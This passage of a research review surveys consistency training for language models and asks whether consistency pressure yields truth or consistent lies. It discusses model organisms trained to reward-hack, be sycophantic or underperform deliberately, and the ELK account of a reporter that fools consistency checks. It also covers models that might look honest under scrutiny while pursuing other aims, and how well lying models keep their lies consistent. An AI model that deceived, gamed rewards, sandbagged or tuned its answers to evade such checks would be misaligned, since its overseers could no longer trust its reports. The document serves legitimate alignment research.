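Most tests of these methods use only cues that point to wrong answers. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested cues that point to right answers. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT and two newer methods on the same 1,213 questions. On questions that the models got wrong without a cue, the original models followed a cue more than half the time, whether it pointed to the right answer or to another wrong one. After training, they followed both kinds of cue much less often, and the drop was about the same for each.

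The training data partly explain this. About 80% of the cues were wrong, and the target was the answer the model had given without the cue, even when the cue was right. For Gemma, that answer disagreed with the correct cue on 144 of 239 questions, so training taught the model to reject correct cues. Correcting the targets with the true answers did not solve the problem, because it also made the model less resistant to wrong cues.

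The improvement also depended on where the cue appeared. All the training cues came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cues to the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of their harmful effect. Training with cues at four positions instead of one made BCT work on cues at the end too, although on Llama this halved its effect on cues at the start.

Training weakened the cue's effect but did not remove the mechanism behind it. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, still carried the cue's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to the values they take without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads.

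A response to a prompt without the cue cannot mention it, so training a model to copy that response also trains it not to mention the cue. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) warns that a model could learn to hide a cue's influence instead of resisting it, and anyone reading its reasoning would then lose useful evidence. The paper proposes matching only how often a behaviour occurs. If a model chooses B in 20% of its responses without a cue and 60% with one, reinforcement learning rewards responses that bring the 60% closer to 20%, whether or not they mention the cue. In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, this method carried over best to new kinds of cue, but part of its advantage on Gemma came from a habit of answering D.

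BCT also trains on a fixed set of responses recorded at the start. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model write a new response to the cued prompt at each step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, scores every token *y*ₜ, and training reduces the average of

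$$\delta_t=\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log p_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

Across three models, the new method lowered the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT lowered it to 11.2%. After BCT for sycophancy, gpt-oss-20b scored 15 to 35 points lower on three tests of general ability, but with the new method it stayed within about seven points of its original scores.

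### Consistency training on models that already have a fault

All these methods assume that the model behaves well when the prompt is clean. Irpan and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, training could make it consistently unsafe, and they filtered their data to avoid this. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied models that already behaved badly. They fine-tuned copies of seven open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to show one of four faults each. Using several random seeds for the smaller models, they produced 108 of these "model organisms".

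| Fault | Training data | What counted as faulty in the test | Average rate before consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Answers that exploit flaws in the scoring | Tricks such as hard-coding the expected output of a program | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Subtly risky financial advice | Harmful answers to open-ended questions | 18.0% |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which "ambiance" goes with praise | Following that pattern in reviews where it is wrong | 40.3% |
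| Sycophancy | About 20 problems on greatest common divisors, with users' correct answers confirmed | Confirming a user's wrong answer | 77.6% |

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Besides ACT and BCT, they used five methods that fine-tune the organism on newly generated answers:

- Self-confidence draws three answers and keeps the one the model rates most probable.
- Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways and lets a separate ranking model choose.
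- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it has the same meaning when the model reasons step by step or answers in a structured format.
- Self-refinement asks the model to improve a draft.
- Self-rewarding asks the model to score its answer from 0 to 5 and adds the score to the training text.

Africa and Mani report 602 runs: 482 with the last five methods on the smaller models, 40 with those methods on the 70-billion-parameter models, and 80 with ACT and BCT. However, their results list 20 runs each of ACT and BCT for every fault, or 160 altogether, which would make the total 682.

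The table shows the average change in each fault rate, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control that fine-tunes the model on one answer per prompt, generated by taking the most probable next token at every step. The control involves no scoring, comparison or selection.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
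|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Control | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs but sycophancy in only two. BCT's effect on sycophancy was less certain, with a reduction in seven of 20 runs. Across all seven methods and model sizes, 63% of runs reduced reward hacking and 72% reduced emergent misalignment, but only 25% reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani rely mainly on these percentages because results varied so much between runs. A run that left the rate unchanged counts as no reduction, which matters most for sycophancy because some model organisms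 had little room to get worse.

The large effects of ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, organisms averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. A model this damaged may stop cheating because it has lost the ability to cheat, and may confirm wrong answers because it can no longer do the arithmetic. Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues saw no comparable drop. The appendix also gives a BCT training loss that compares predictions over the shared ending of the two prompts, whereas Chua and colleagues trained on complete responses. These results are therefore weak evidence about either method as its developers used it.

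### When choosing high-scoring answers amplifies a fault

Africa and Mani prove a proposition about methods such as self-confidence, which draw *k* answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(*s*) be the probability that an answer with score *s* is faulty:

$$\eta(s)=\Pr(\text{faulty}\mid \text{score}=s).$$

If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and increasing *k* never lowers that risk. If η never rises, the reverse holds. This is because the probability of choosing a faulty answer is the average of η(*S*₍ₖ₎), where *S*₍ₖ₎ is the highest of *k* scores and tends to increase with *k*.

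Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are faulty. A random answer is faulty 50% of the time. The best of three is a high-scoring answer unless all three score low, which happens one time in eight, so it is faulty 57.5% of the time. With 16 answers, the figure is almost exactly 60%. It can't go any higher, because selection only makes a high-scoring answer more likely, and 60% of those are faulty.

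That limit matters because most of the curves were nearly flat. For diverse decoding and reward hacking in the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, between 47% and 56% of answers were faulty at every level of the score. Always selecting answers from one end of that curve would change the share of faulty training answers by at most nine percentage points. Most of the other curves also varied by less than ten points. Selection among answers is therefore unlikely to explain the largest changes in the trained models.

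A second test, in which Africa and Mani varied *k* for reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B, supports this conclusion. If selection caused the improvement, it should vanish at *k* = 1, when there is nothing to choose from.

| Method | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 | *k* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | −22.0 | −11.9 | −7.3 | 0.0 | −7.3 |
| Self-confidence | −17.1 | −12.2 | −19.5 | −17.0 | −9.8 |
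| Diverse decoding | −14.6 | +9.8 | +4.9 | −7.3 | −9.8 |

A single answer worked best for two of the methods, and for the third it worked nearly as well as the best setting. Africa and Mani suggest that the main cause is a distributional shift: the generated answers differ as a group from what the organism would normally produce, and training on them moves the model toward them regardless of which candidate is selected.

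The source of the answers also mattered. Replacing half of the generated answers with ones from the original 8-billion-parameter model increased the drop in reward hacking from 19.5 to 39.0 points. Using answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model instead reduced the drop from 24.9 to 2.4 points. The 19.5 and 24.9 figures should match because no answers were replaced in either case, so differences of about five points may be noise. The sizes of the drops are also uncertain because the appendix gives a starting rate of 22.78% for these tests, which could not fall by 39 points, while an example elsewhere puts the same model's rate at about 76%.

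### The control and the rise in sycophancy

The control reduced reward hacking in 70% of its runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so fine-tuning a model on its own answers was enough for some improvement. But in matched comparisons, diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 28.9 points more than the control, and BCT by 34.4 points more.

The control did not raise sycophancy, whereas four of the five methods that generate answers did. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection cause the rise, but the evidence is thin. Only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control, and most of the methods also sampled their answers more randomly than the control did. Self-refinement and self-rewarding, which had the largest increases of the five, do not choose between candidate answers. These procedures seem to encourage agreement with the user, but selection may not be the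 reason. In a further test, an independent reward model chose the answers, and sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs, although the average increase was only 1.5 points.

Africa and Mani's broader explanation is that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When they compared how an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model answered the same prompts, the difference was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This is suggestive, but the reward-hacking tasks were also far more varied than problems about common divisors, so we would expect more varied answers anyway.

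The increase in sycophancy also depended heavily on the starting model. Averaged over the five answer-generating methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training as an assistant, and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. Each of the five smaller models contributed about the same number of runs, so the base Llama model seems to account for nearly all of the 4.2-point average increase in sycophancy from these methods.

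Africa and Mani also attribute the difference from Irpan's results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary assistants, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, so training extended that behaviour to the cued prompts. The organisms were already sycophantic, and Africa and Mani argue that even their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic. This is plausible in general, but it doesn't fit their example for ACT and BCT, in which the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and the user proposes 14 in the cued prompt. The clean prompt contains no user's answer to agree with, so damage to the models may better explain the rise in that setting.

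### Larger models, recommendations and limits

Some effects reversed in the two 70-billion-parameter models. Reward hacking rose by 23.0 points on average and did not fall in any of its ten runs, and sycophancy rose by 8.2 points. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten of its runs, by 22.2 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may carry out reward hacking more coherently, which would make it harder to remove. They call these results exploratory because the ten runs for each fault came from only two organisms, one per model.

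Consistency training also changed behaviour it did not target. The average score on StrongREJECT, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani interpret this as greater compliance with harmful requests, although they treat higher scores as safer in one passage of their appendix.

They recommend that developers reduce coherent faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, for example through ordinary safety training. They also advise against relying on more candidate answers to make the result safer. Developers should test for faults after consistency training as well as before, particularly when they change the size of the model.

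Africa and Mani induced all four faults artificially, and for several of them a language model judged which answers were faulty. They did not test scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, or deceptive alignment, in which it behaves well during training for strategic reasons. They expect both of these faults to be coherent and goal-directed. They measured only how often a fault appeared, not whether the false answers agreed with one another, so they would have missed it if an organism confirmed a wrong divisor and then contradicted itself on the next question.

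## Whether consistency pressure favours truth or a consistent false story

A model trained against contradictions can avoid them by telling the truth or by making its lies consistent. Africa and Mani's results don't settle which one consistency training encourages. Both sides rely mostly on argument, though a few experiments are relevant.

### The argument for truth

A truthful model can answer every question from one picture of the world. If it represents a swallow as a bird, its answers about feathers, gills and eggs all come from that representation, so they agree whichever ones someone compares. A lying model has to invent answers that agree, usually without being able to predict which checks will come. If each false answer fits the others 95% of the time, the model has only about an 8% chance of passing 50 independent checks.

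Checks also reduce the number of possible false stories. Take four statements: a swallow is a bird, it is a fish, it has feathers, and it has gills. There are 16 ways to answer yes or no to all four. Suppose that a swallow must be either a bird or a fish but not both, that all birds and only birds have feathers, and that all fish and only fish have gills. Only two sets of answers remain, the truth and one consistent false story.

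The hope that consistency pressure favours truth is strongest when developers can verify some kinds of answers directly. For example, a model might learn French from ordinary text and answer questions in English about French sentences. If its developers don't speak French, they can still use a dictionary and a grammar book to verify its answers about definitions and grammar. They can't verify what it reports about a writer's tone, but they can penalise reports that clash with the literal meaning or change whenever the same phrase appears elsewhere. With enough penalties, the only models left either report the tone truthfully or invent it very convincingly. Since the model already has to be truthful about grammar and definitions, being truthful about tone as well may be the easiest thing to learn.

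One reply is that rewarding plausible answers tends to produce answers that are plausible but not always correct. Many mixtures of honesty and invention may also pass the checks, such as being accurate except where nobody could notice an error. Training would then hide the remaining errors without removing their cause. Both the hope and the reply are predictions about how models generalise, not experimental results.

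### A second picture of the world

A liar doesn't have to invent its answers one at a time. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what will happen and what the security camera will show. Another, the reporter, answers people's questions about what happens. Developers train the reporter on simple situations in which people can tell what happened.

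Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" puts into words what the predictor represents as true. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their reports differ only when the video misleads people. If a thief hacks the camera and takes the diamond, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The system as a whole represents the human simulator's statement as false, so the statement counts as a lie in the sense used here, even if nothing in the system aims to deceive. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does.

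The human simulator weakens the argument that consistency pressure favours truth, because it also answers from a single picture of the world. That picture is false in places, but it is detailed and fairly coherent, and people use the same picture to write the consistency checks.

Some checks could still expose a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposed solutions, describes a thief who hides the theft of a diamond by raising a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond in place. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth it rises between two frames, so the video doesn't show it moving. A direct translator gives nearly the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator reports the diamond missing on the first nine and safe on the tenth.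 However, it is hard to define which situations are similar. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes what is stored but makes it describe a very different situation.

Christiano and colleagues work through a subtler check, using an example in which some feature of the system's plan, such as repeatedly reading the same place in memory, helps to corrupt the camera. People can see this feature but don't know what it does. When it is present, the predictor assigns a 49% chance that someone has tampered with the camera and a 1% chance that the system has really stopped the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator assigns the two explanations equal probability. It rarely reports both, since either one is enough to explain the video.

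| Reporter | Reports tampering | Reports thief stopped | Both, if the two were unrelated | Both, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 6.3% | Under 1% |

Each of the human simulator's answers looks reasonable by itself. But across many cases, two events that should be unrelated almost never occur together in its answers, which suggests that the reporter is inferring what happened from the video.

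### How a false reporter could pass

Christiano and colleagues then describe how a reporter could cheat on this check. It starts with the human simulator's answers, searches for pairs of facts that would show a suspicious correlation, and adjusts its answers to cancel the correlation while still matching the video. Choosing the right adjustments requires information about where people's expectations are wrong. Getting this from the full predictor would take a lot of computation, but a model only slightly larger than the human picture might find enough of the errors. In their illustration, this intermediate model is twice the size of the human picture and the predictor is a trillion times its size, so cheating could take far less computation than honest translation.

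Such a small model may not find most of the errors. But the most suspicious correlations should appear where people's expectations are most wrong, and those errors are probably the easiest to find. Christiano and colleagues call their argument far from conclusive, and they think some check might exist that makes honesty much easier than cheating. But they suspect there is always some way to cheat, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

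If a truthful reporter and a false one both pass every check, training favours whichever fits the known answers better or is easier to learn. A truthful reporter can score worse than a false one, because people misunderstand some relationships and will write checks that true answers fail. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that checks would have to allow for human errors without becoming trivial.

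### Facts that no check pins down

Some facts are unconnected to anything else the investigator asks about. Adding "the swallow in the barn is female" to the four statements above doubles the number of consistent sets from two to four, and no rule about birds or fish will reduce it. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A reporter could give any answer to such questions without contradicting itself.

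An investigator can leave out clearly irrelevant questions, but the Alignment Research Center points out that consistency checks may also leave open the question the investigator most wants answered. When tampering is possible, the video is consistent with both tampering and no tampering, so observation doesn't settle whether it occurred.

Looking inside the model doesn't automatically close this gap. One proposal was to edit the predictor's internal state so that the reporter gives a different answer to one question, recompute everything that follows, and check whether the reporter's other answers change sensibly. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that checks one part of the predictor for signs of such edits. When it detects an edit, it treats the change as a description of a hypothetical situation and computes what a person would believe in that situation. Its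 new answers would pass every consistency test but have little to do with what the predictor represents.

These counterexamples show only that a training method could fail. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, so a counterexample counts even if nobody has shown that a real model works this way. The counterexamples are good reasons not to treat consistency as proof of honesty, but weak evidence about what training usually produces.

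### Experiments with consistent falsehoods

A small experiment tests one part of the dispute, whether a model trained on truth and falsehood in equal amounts will come to favour the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, and in the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

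Krestnikov measured how the model divided its probability between the correct solution and every wrong one that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when trained with random errors, a modest preference for the truth. When trained with the false rule, it scored 49.3% on problems where the right and wrong solutions were equally long, so it had no preference. When the models wrote their own solutions to 500 test problems, the one trained with random errors got 52.8% right and the one trained with the false rule got 35.5%. Larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, showed the same contrast in their probabilities.

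When the errors were consistent, frequency mattered much more than truth. If 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and if 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. The result also held for ordinary text. Models were trained on equal numbers of unaltered Wikipedia paragraphs and paragraphs in which every "France" had been changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". They preferred the true version of a new paragraph slightly less than half the time.

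The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest of the working correct. It lost to the truth, with the correct solution getting 55.6%. This would fit the idea that a falsehood is harder to maintain among true statements, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the result. In another variant, which added chained verification, the correct solution also won more of the direct comparisons, but Krestnikov did not apply the stricter measure there.

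These models learned to predict text with no penalty for contradictions, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Most of the false rules also had no consequences outside their own type of problem, whereas a lie about the world usually conflicts with many other facts. The experiment therefore undermines the idea that training inherently favours truth over consistent falsehood. It does not test the stronger argument that many connected checks make a false story too hard to maintain.

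### The position paper's objections and replies

Pres and colleagues discuss several ways that training for consistency could backfire. If people judge how consistent a model is, the model may learn to satisfy them instead of becoming consistent. The risk is greater when they judge written explanations, because people are easily persuaded by explanations that sound plausible.

A deeper objection is that consistency pressure may give a model a representation of itself that helps it deceive. If a model must behave consistently across many contexts and match its own descriptions of its behaviour, it may be efficient for it to store a single representation of what it is and how it tends to act. Pres and colleagues note that such a self-model could help it recognise when someone is training or testing it. It could then follow a coherent policy of appearing honest under scrutiny and pursuing other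 aims the rest of the time, so an investigator's checks would only cover behaviour that looks honest.

They don't consider these objections decisive. They reply that a model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully might report an intention to deceive, and cite an earlier experiment in which a misaligned model did report its misalignment. They also expect auditors to be able to compare a model's explanations with its actions, as well as look for individual failures. They argue that if these checks cover a varied enough range of inputs, deception becomes harder to sustain and easier to find. They still want separate tests for deception and for awareness of being tested.

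The first reply depends on training that makes the model's descriptions faithful. In one case, Self-CTRL, a method for matching descriptions to behaviour by some of the same researchers, resolved a conflict between a rule and a discriminatory answer by removing the mention of discrimination from the rule. The argument about many checks is more persuasive, but it applies best to a model that improvises its lies. More checks of the same kind do little to catch a model that answers from a complete false picture of the world. Consistency pressure could therefore expose clumsy liars while selecting for capable ones, in which case both sides would be right about different models.

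### Repairing outside the model or in its weights

In practice, this dispute matters more for some repair methods than for others. The claims about lying below are inferences from how the methods work, except where they refer to an experiment.

A solver such as the one in ConCoRD corrects answers after the model has given them. The model isn't rewarded for consistency, so the repair does not train it to build a consistent false story, and its raw answers still contain any contradictions that a lie produced. Training with a consistency penalty changes the raw answers themselves. A developer could keep a copy of the model from before this training and ask both versions the same questions. If the earlier version contradicts itself about a topic and the later one is consistent, the later answers are worth checking for a false story, although most such changes will be honest repairs.

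LogicVault and the method from Salla and colleagues fall in between, because they leave the weights alone but show the model its conflicting answers and ask it to revise them. This helps an honest model find its mistake, but it also shows a lying model which statements gave it away and lets it fix its story within the same conversation. BeliefBank's reminders similarly help a lying model keep track of what it has already claimed. An investigator should therefore collect all the raw answers, in separate conversations, before showing the model any conflicts. If developers later train the model on its corrected answers, the repair changes the weights too.

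### Keeping the corrections as evidence

A solver can also keep a high-confidence lie and replace the truthful answers that conflict with it, so the corrected answers alone may mislead an investigator. A useful log would record each raw answer with its confidence, the solver's replacement and the rules that forced the change.

A single correction is weak evidence of lying, since ConCoRD changed about 8% of Macaw-3B's honest answers. At that rate, an honest model that gave 200 answers on one topic would have about 16 of them changed. If the changes were independent, 24 or more would occur less than 5% of the time. But honest errors also cluster by topic, so even 24 changes would only justify asking further questions. A stronger sign would be a group of corrections that all keep one claim and change answers that conflict with it, especially if the model assigns much more confidence to that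 claim than to related facts.

### Holding back some kinds of check

Developers could train on some relations, such as paraphrase and implication, and save others, such as negation, for testing. A model that had learned to keep its lies consistent only on the trained relations would still contradict itself on the others.

Experiments on honest errors suggest that training can be narrow enough for this to work, but training on one relation can also make a model less consistent on another. When Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on implications, its negation violations rose from 66% to 99%. If a model fails nearly every negation check when it is honest, those failures can't be used to detect lies. The reserved relations therefore have to be ones that honest models already satisfy most of the time, and after training, developers need to measure again how often honest answers violate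 them.

Pres and colleagues hope for the opposite result, that training on some relations will teach models to be consistent in general, much as training on some instructions teaches them to follow others. That would help detection by lowering the honest floor on the reserved checks. But a model that had learned to be consistent in general might also make its lies consistent. To find out, developers would have to measure both rates on the reserved relations, using a model known to be lying.

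### Anchoring to known truths

The rules in the swallow example allow two consistent stories, but verifying that swallows have feathers eliminates the false one. The semantic loss showed the same effect when "bird" was known to be true, and Dragonevskiy's training became more reliable when it penalised wrong answers to the statements used in the bets. A verified fact only helps if the rules connect it to the lie. Knowing that swallows have feathers doesn't help detect a lie about the sex of the one in the barn.

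Anchors also fail to rule out a human simulator if they are all facts that people already believe, because the simulator gets those right. More useful anchors are cases where a quick observer would be wrong and a careful investigation has established the truth. But the Alignment Research Center notes that a model trained on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators could learn to imitate an evaluator who is slightly better than the best one in the data, and still fail to report tampering that such an evaluator would miss.

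Anchoring on easy facts has only partly worked in experiments. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* trained a classifier on a model's internal activations, using labelled comparisons of which number is larger, then used it to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. The classifier did worse when a character in the prompt agreed with one solution, as did the methods that used no labels. Combining easy labels with a search for consistency helped only sometimes.

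### Preserving disagreement

Repairs that favour the majority answer can discard a lone honest one. Christiano and colleagues instead suggest training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as suspect if even one of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training and then fails will most likely fail by repeating what people would believe, so an alarming answer that people would not have expected deserves attention. The rule stops working if training rewards reporters for being alarming or different. The Alignment Research Center argues that selecting reporters that agree with one another would not help, because if human simulators, which repeat what people would believe, are easier to learn, they will form the majority.

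Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about examining why a reporter is consistent. A direct translator's answers agree because the facts inside the predictor agree, while a human simulator's answers agree because it searched for a story that fits. Two reporters with identical violation rates could be consistent for these different reasons. But the researchers had no definition of a "reason" precise enough to turn the idea into a training method.

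## How well models keep their lies consistent

Researchers can partly settle whether lying models contradict themselves by asking about a lie again and counting how often the later answers fit it. Few have done this, and most of those asked only one or two follow-up questions per lie. The argument that a false story is hard to maintain is about answering many connected questions, so these experiments test only the easiest case.

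### Larger models and reaffirmed lies

In *Tall Tales at Different Scales* (2023), Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues first measured consistency in models that had no reason to lie. They used paraphrased questions from Elazar and colleagues' collection, and scenarios in which the model chose between two actions. For example, a model that represents bananas as richer in potassium than apples should suggest a banana to someone whose doctor recommends potassium. The base version of GPT-3 was consistent on less than 10% of the paraphrases and about 50% of the scenarios, no better than chance. Later versions reached 75% and 80%. GPT-4 exceeded 90% on both with techniques such as worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The samples were small, with ten questions and twelve scenario topics, but the results suggest that models with no reason to lie were already becoming more consistent as they grew.

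The researchers then trained models on answers approved by a biased judge, a second model that had learned wrong labels for questions about fruit. The trained models gave false answers about fruit, and some seem to have been lying. When a passage said that apples have low potassium, one version of GPT-3.5 answered that apples are known for high potassium. When the passage said that apples have high potassium, the model answered that they have low potassium. A model that had misread the passage would be unlikely to contradict it both times.

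The models then had to answer "Are you sure?" with yes or no. Small models answered almost at random. GPT-3.5, trained only on the wrongly judged fruit questions, stood by its false answers and retracted true ones on every topic, although its training had not included this follow-up question.

This is weaker evidence that a model is maintaining a consistent story than it looks. A model that gives the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question will also confirm its false statements, retract its true ones, and pass paraphrase and negation checks. But it will fail a mutual exclusion check, because it will answer "yes" both when asked whether a swallow is a fish and when asked whether it is an insect.

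The trained GPT-3.5 kept a lie consistent in one task but not in another. It said that bananas are green. When Hofstätter and colleagues asked what to paint with a girl who likes fruit and the color yellow, it chose an apple over a banana, which fits the false claim, but when they asked what would add a splash of yellow to a still life, it chose the banana.

### Asking again after a lie

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, measured how often a model's second answer was consistent with its first. They used 600 questions on trivia, translation and arithmetic, and called a wrong answer deceptive if the same model answered correctly under ordinary conditions. After an unrelated task, they asked the trivia questions again in different words, and followed up the translation and arithmetic questions with new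 ones that built on the false answer. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with manual checks, to judge whether a second false answer agreed with the first.

The table combines two versions of the test for GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini. The last column gives the share of all first lies that the model followed with a second, matching lie.

| Model | First lies | Second answer also false | Of these, matched the first | Matching second lie, of all first lies |
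|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 383 | 91% | 75% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 553 | 77% | 88% | 67% |
| o1-preview | 178 | 47% | 60% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,090 | 8% | 51% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,007 | 7% | 53% | 4% |

Vaugrante and colleagues emphasize the fourth column, in which GPT-4o appears to lie fairly consistently. The last column matters more for lie detection, because a model that returns to the truth also contradicts its lie. By that measure, GPT-4o failed to support about a third of its lies, and Llama and Gemini failed to support 96% of theirs.

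The results give the violation rate for liars but not for honest answers. If honest models failed 5% of such follow-ups, one question would be enough to catch a liar like Llama, with 5% false alarms and 4% misses. Catching a liar like GPT-4o would take about 16 questions, each about a different lie, according to the formula for independent checks.

The reason the models differ so much is less clear. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that Llama and Gemini could not combine the necessary steps of reasoning. But these models may have stopped trying to deceive after the unrelated task, in which case their results are weak evidence of how hard it is to keep a lie consistent. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier. The two that kept their lies most consistent were still caught often, even though a reworded trivia question is about the easiest check to pass.

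### Pressured answers and doubtful labels

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models a question neutrally, then again in a situation that gave them a reason to lie, such as playing a spokesperson for a family with a scandal to hide. If the two answers conflicted, the second was a candidate lie. The researchers then asked "Are you sure?" to see whether the model would stand by its answer. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings from eight families of models.

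The researchers noticed that models sometimes repeated a lie when asked within the conversation whether they had lied, but give no overall rate for this. Models were better at spotting lies when the question was about "the AI in this conversation" instead of "you".

The labels were unreliable. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full information about the correct answers, about 25% of the labels changed. In settings where a user expressed an opinion, some answers changed at random, both towards the opinion and away from it, but the original labels counted every change towards it as a lie.

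Comparing a model's neutral answer with its answer under pressure can mistake honest inconsistency for lying, because honest models also fail consistency checks. Suppose 10% of cases contain a lie that always changes the answer, and honest answers change in 8% of the remaining cases. Then honest changes make up 7.2% of all cases and lies make up 10%, so about 42% of the supposed lies are honest errors.

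A reviewing model helps but makes its own errors. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten examples of sycophancy but on only six of ten from deception games. It was also instructed to count omissions and evasions as lies, which is a broader definition than a model making a statement it represents as false.

Hopkins and colleagues used the reviewed labels to fine-tune versions of Google's Gemma 3 as lie detectors. Their AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The detectors seem to have learned to recognize each setting. One possible reason is that some of the "lies" were not lies, because a model playing a spokesperson may represent the facts differently while in that role.

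### Supposed liars without a contrary belief

Models trained to lie have a similar problem. A model trained to say something false may come to represent it as true, or it may learn a fixed response to certain words. It isn't lying in either case. For this reason, Cooney and colleagues doubted that most of the model organisms in their survey were lying. For three of the seven families, the developers had tested only whether the trained behaviour appeared. One of these three families underperformed on tests, and its developers wrote that the models probably did not think of themselves as underperforming.

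The survey's best evidence of consistency came from models trained to assume a user's gender and deny doing so. But when Cooney and colleagues tried new situations in which gender mattered, a model trained to assume the user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

The researchers built 13 model organisms of their own by training two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on seven kinds of hidden behaviour, including inventing citations and deliberately failing at mathematics. They kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They tested some of the organisms on unfamiliar tasks that called for the belief without asking about it. Organisms that assumed a gender acted on that assumption in 60% of cases when built from the older Qwen model and 78% when built from the newer one. Those that deliberately underperformed at mathematics reasoned about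 doing so on 94% of new problems. Even a perfect organism might score below 100%, since some tasks had acceptable answers that did not draw on the belief.

Without such verification, a measured violation rate can be too low or too high. If training has made the model believe the false statement, its later answers will agree with that statement for the same reason that honest answers agree, and the rate will understate how inconsistent liars are. The rate will overstate it if the model has learned only to give the false answer to particular wordings, because the model will then answer truthfully as soon as the wording changes.

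Honest answers mislabelled as lies also narrow the measured gap between the two rates. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the labels in an existing dataset in which models answered hazardous questions under pressure. Its judgments differed from 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. If 34% of the answers labelled as lies in a test were honest, true rates of 30% for liars and 8% for honest answers would produce a measured rate for liars of about 22.5%. An investigator relying on that figure would plan for about 61 checks when 30 would be enough.

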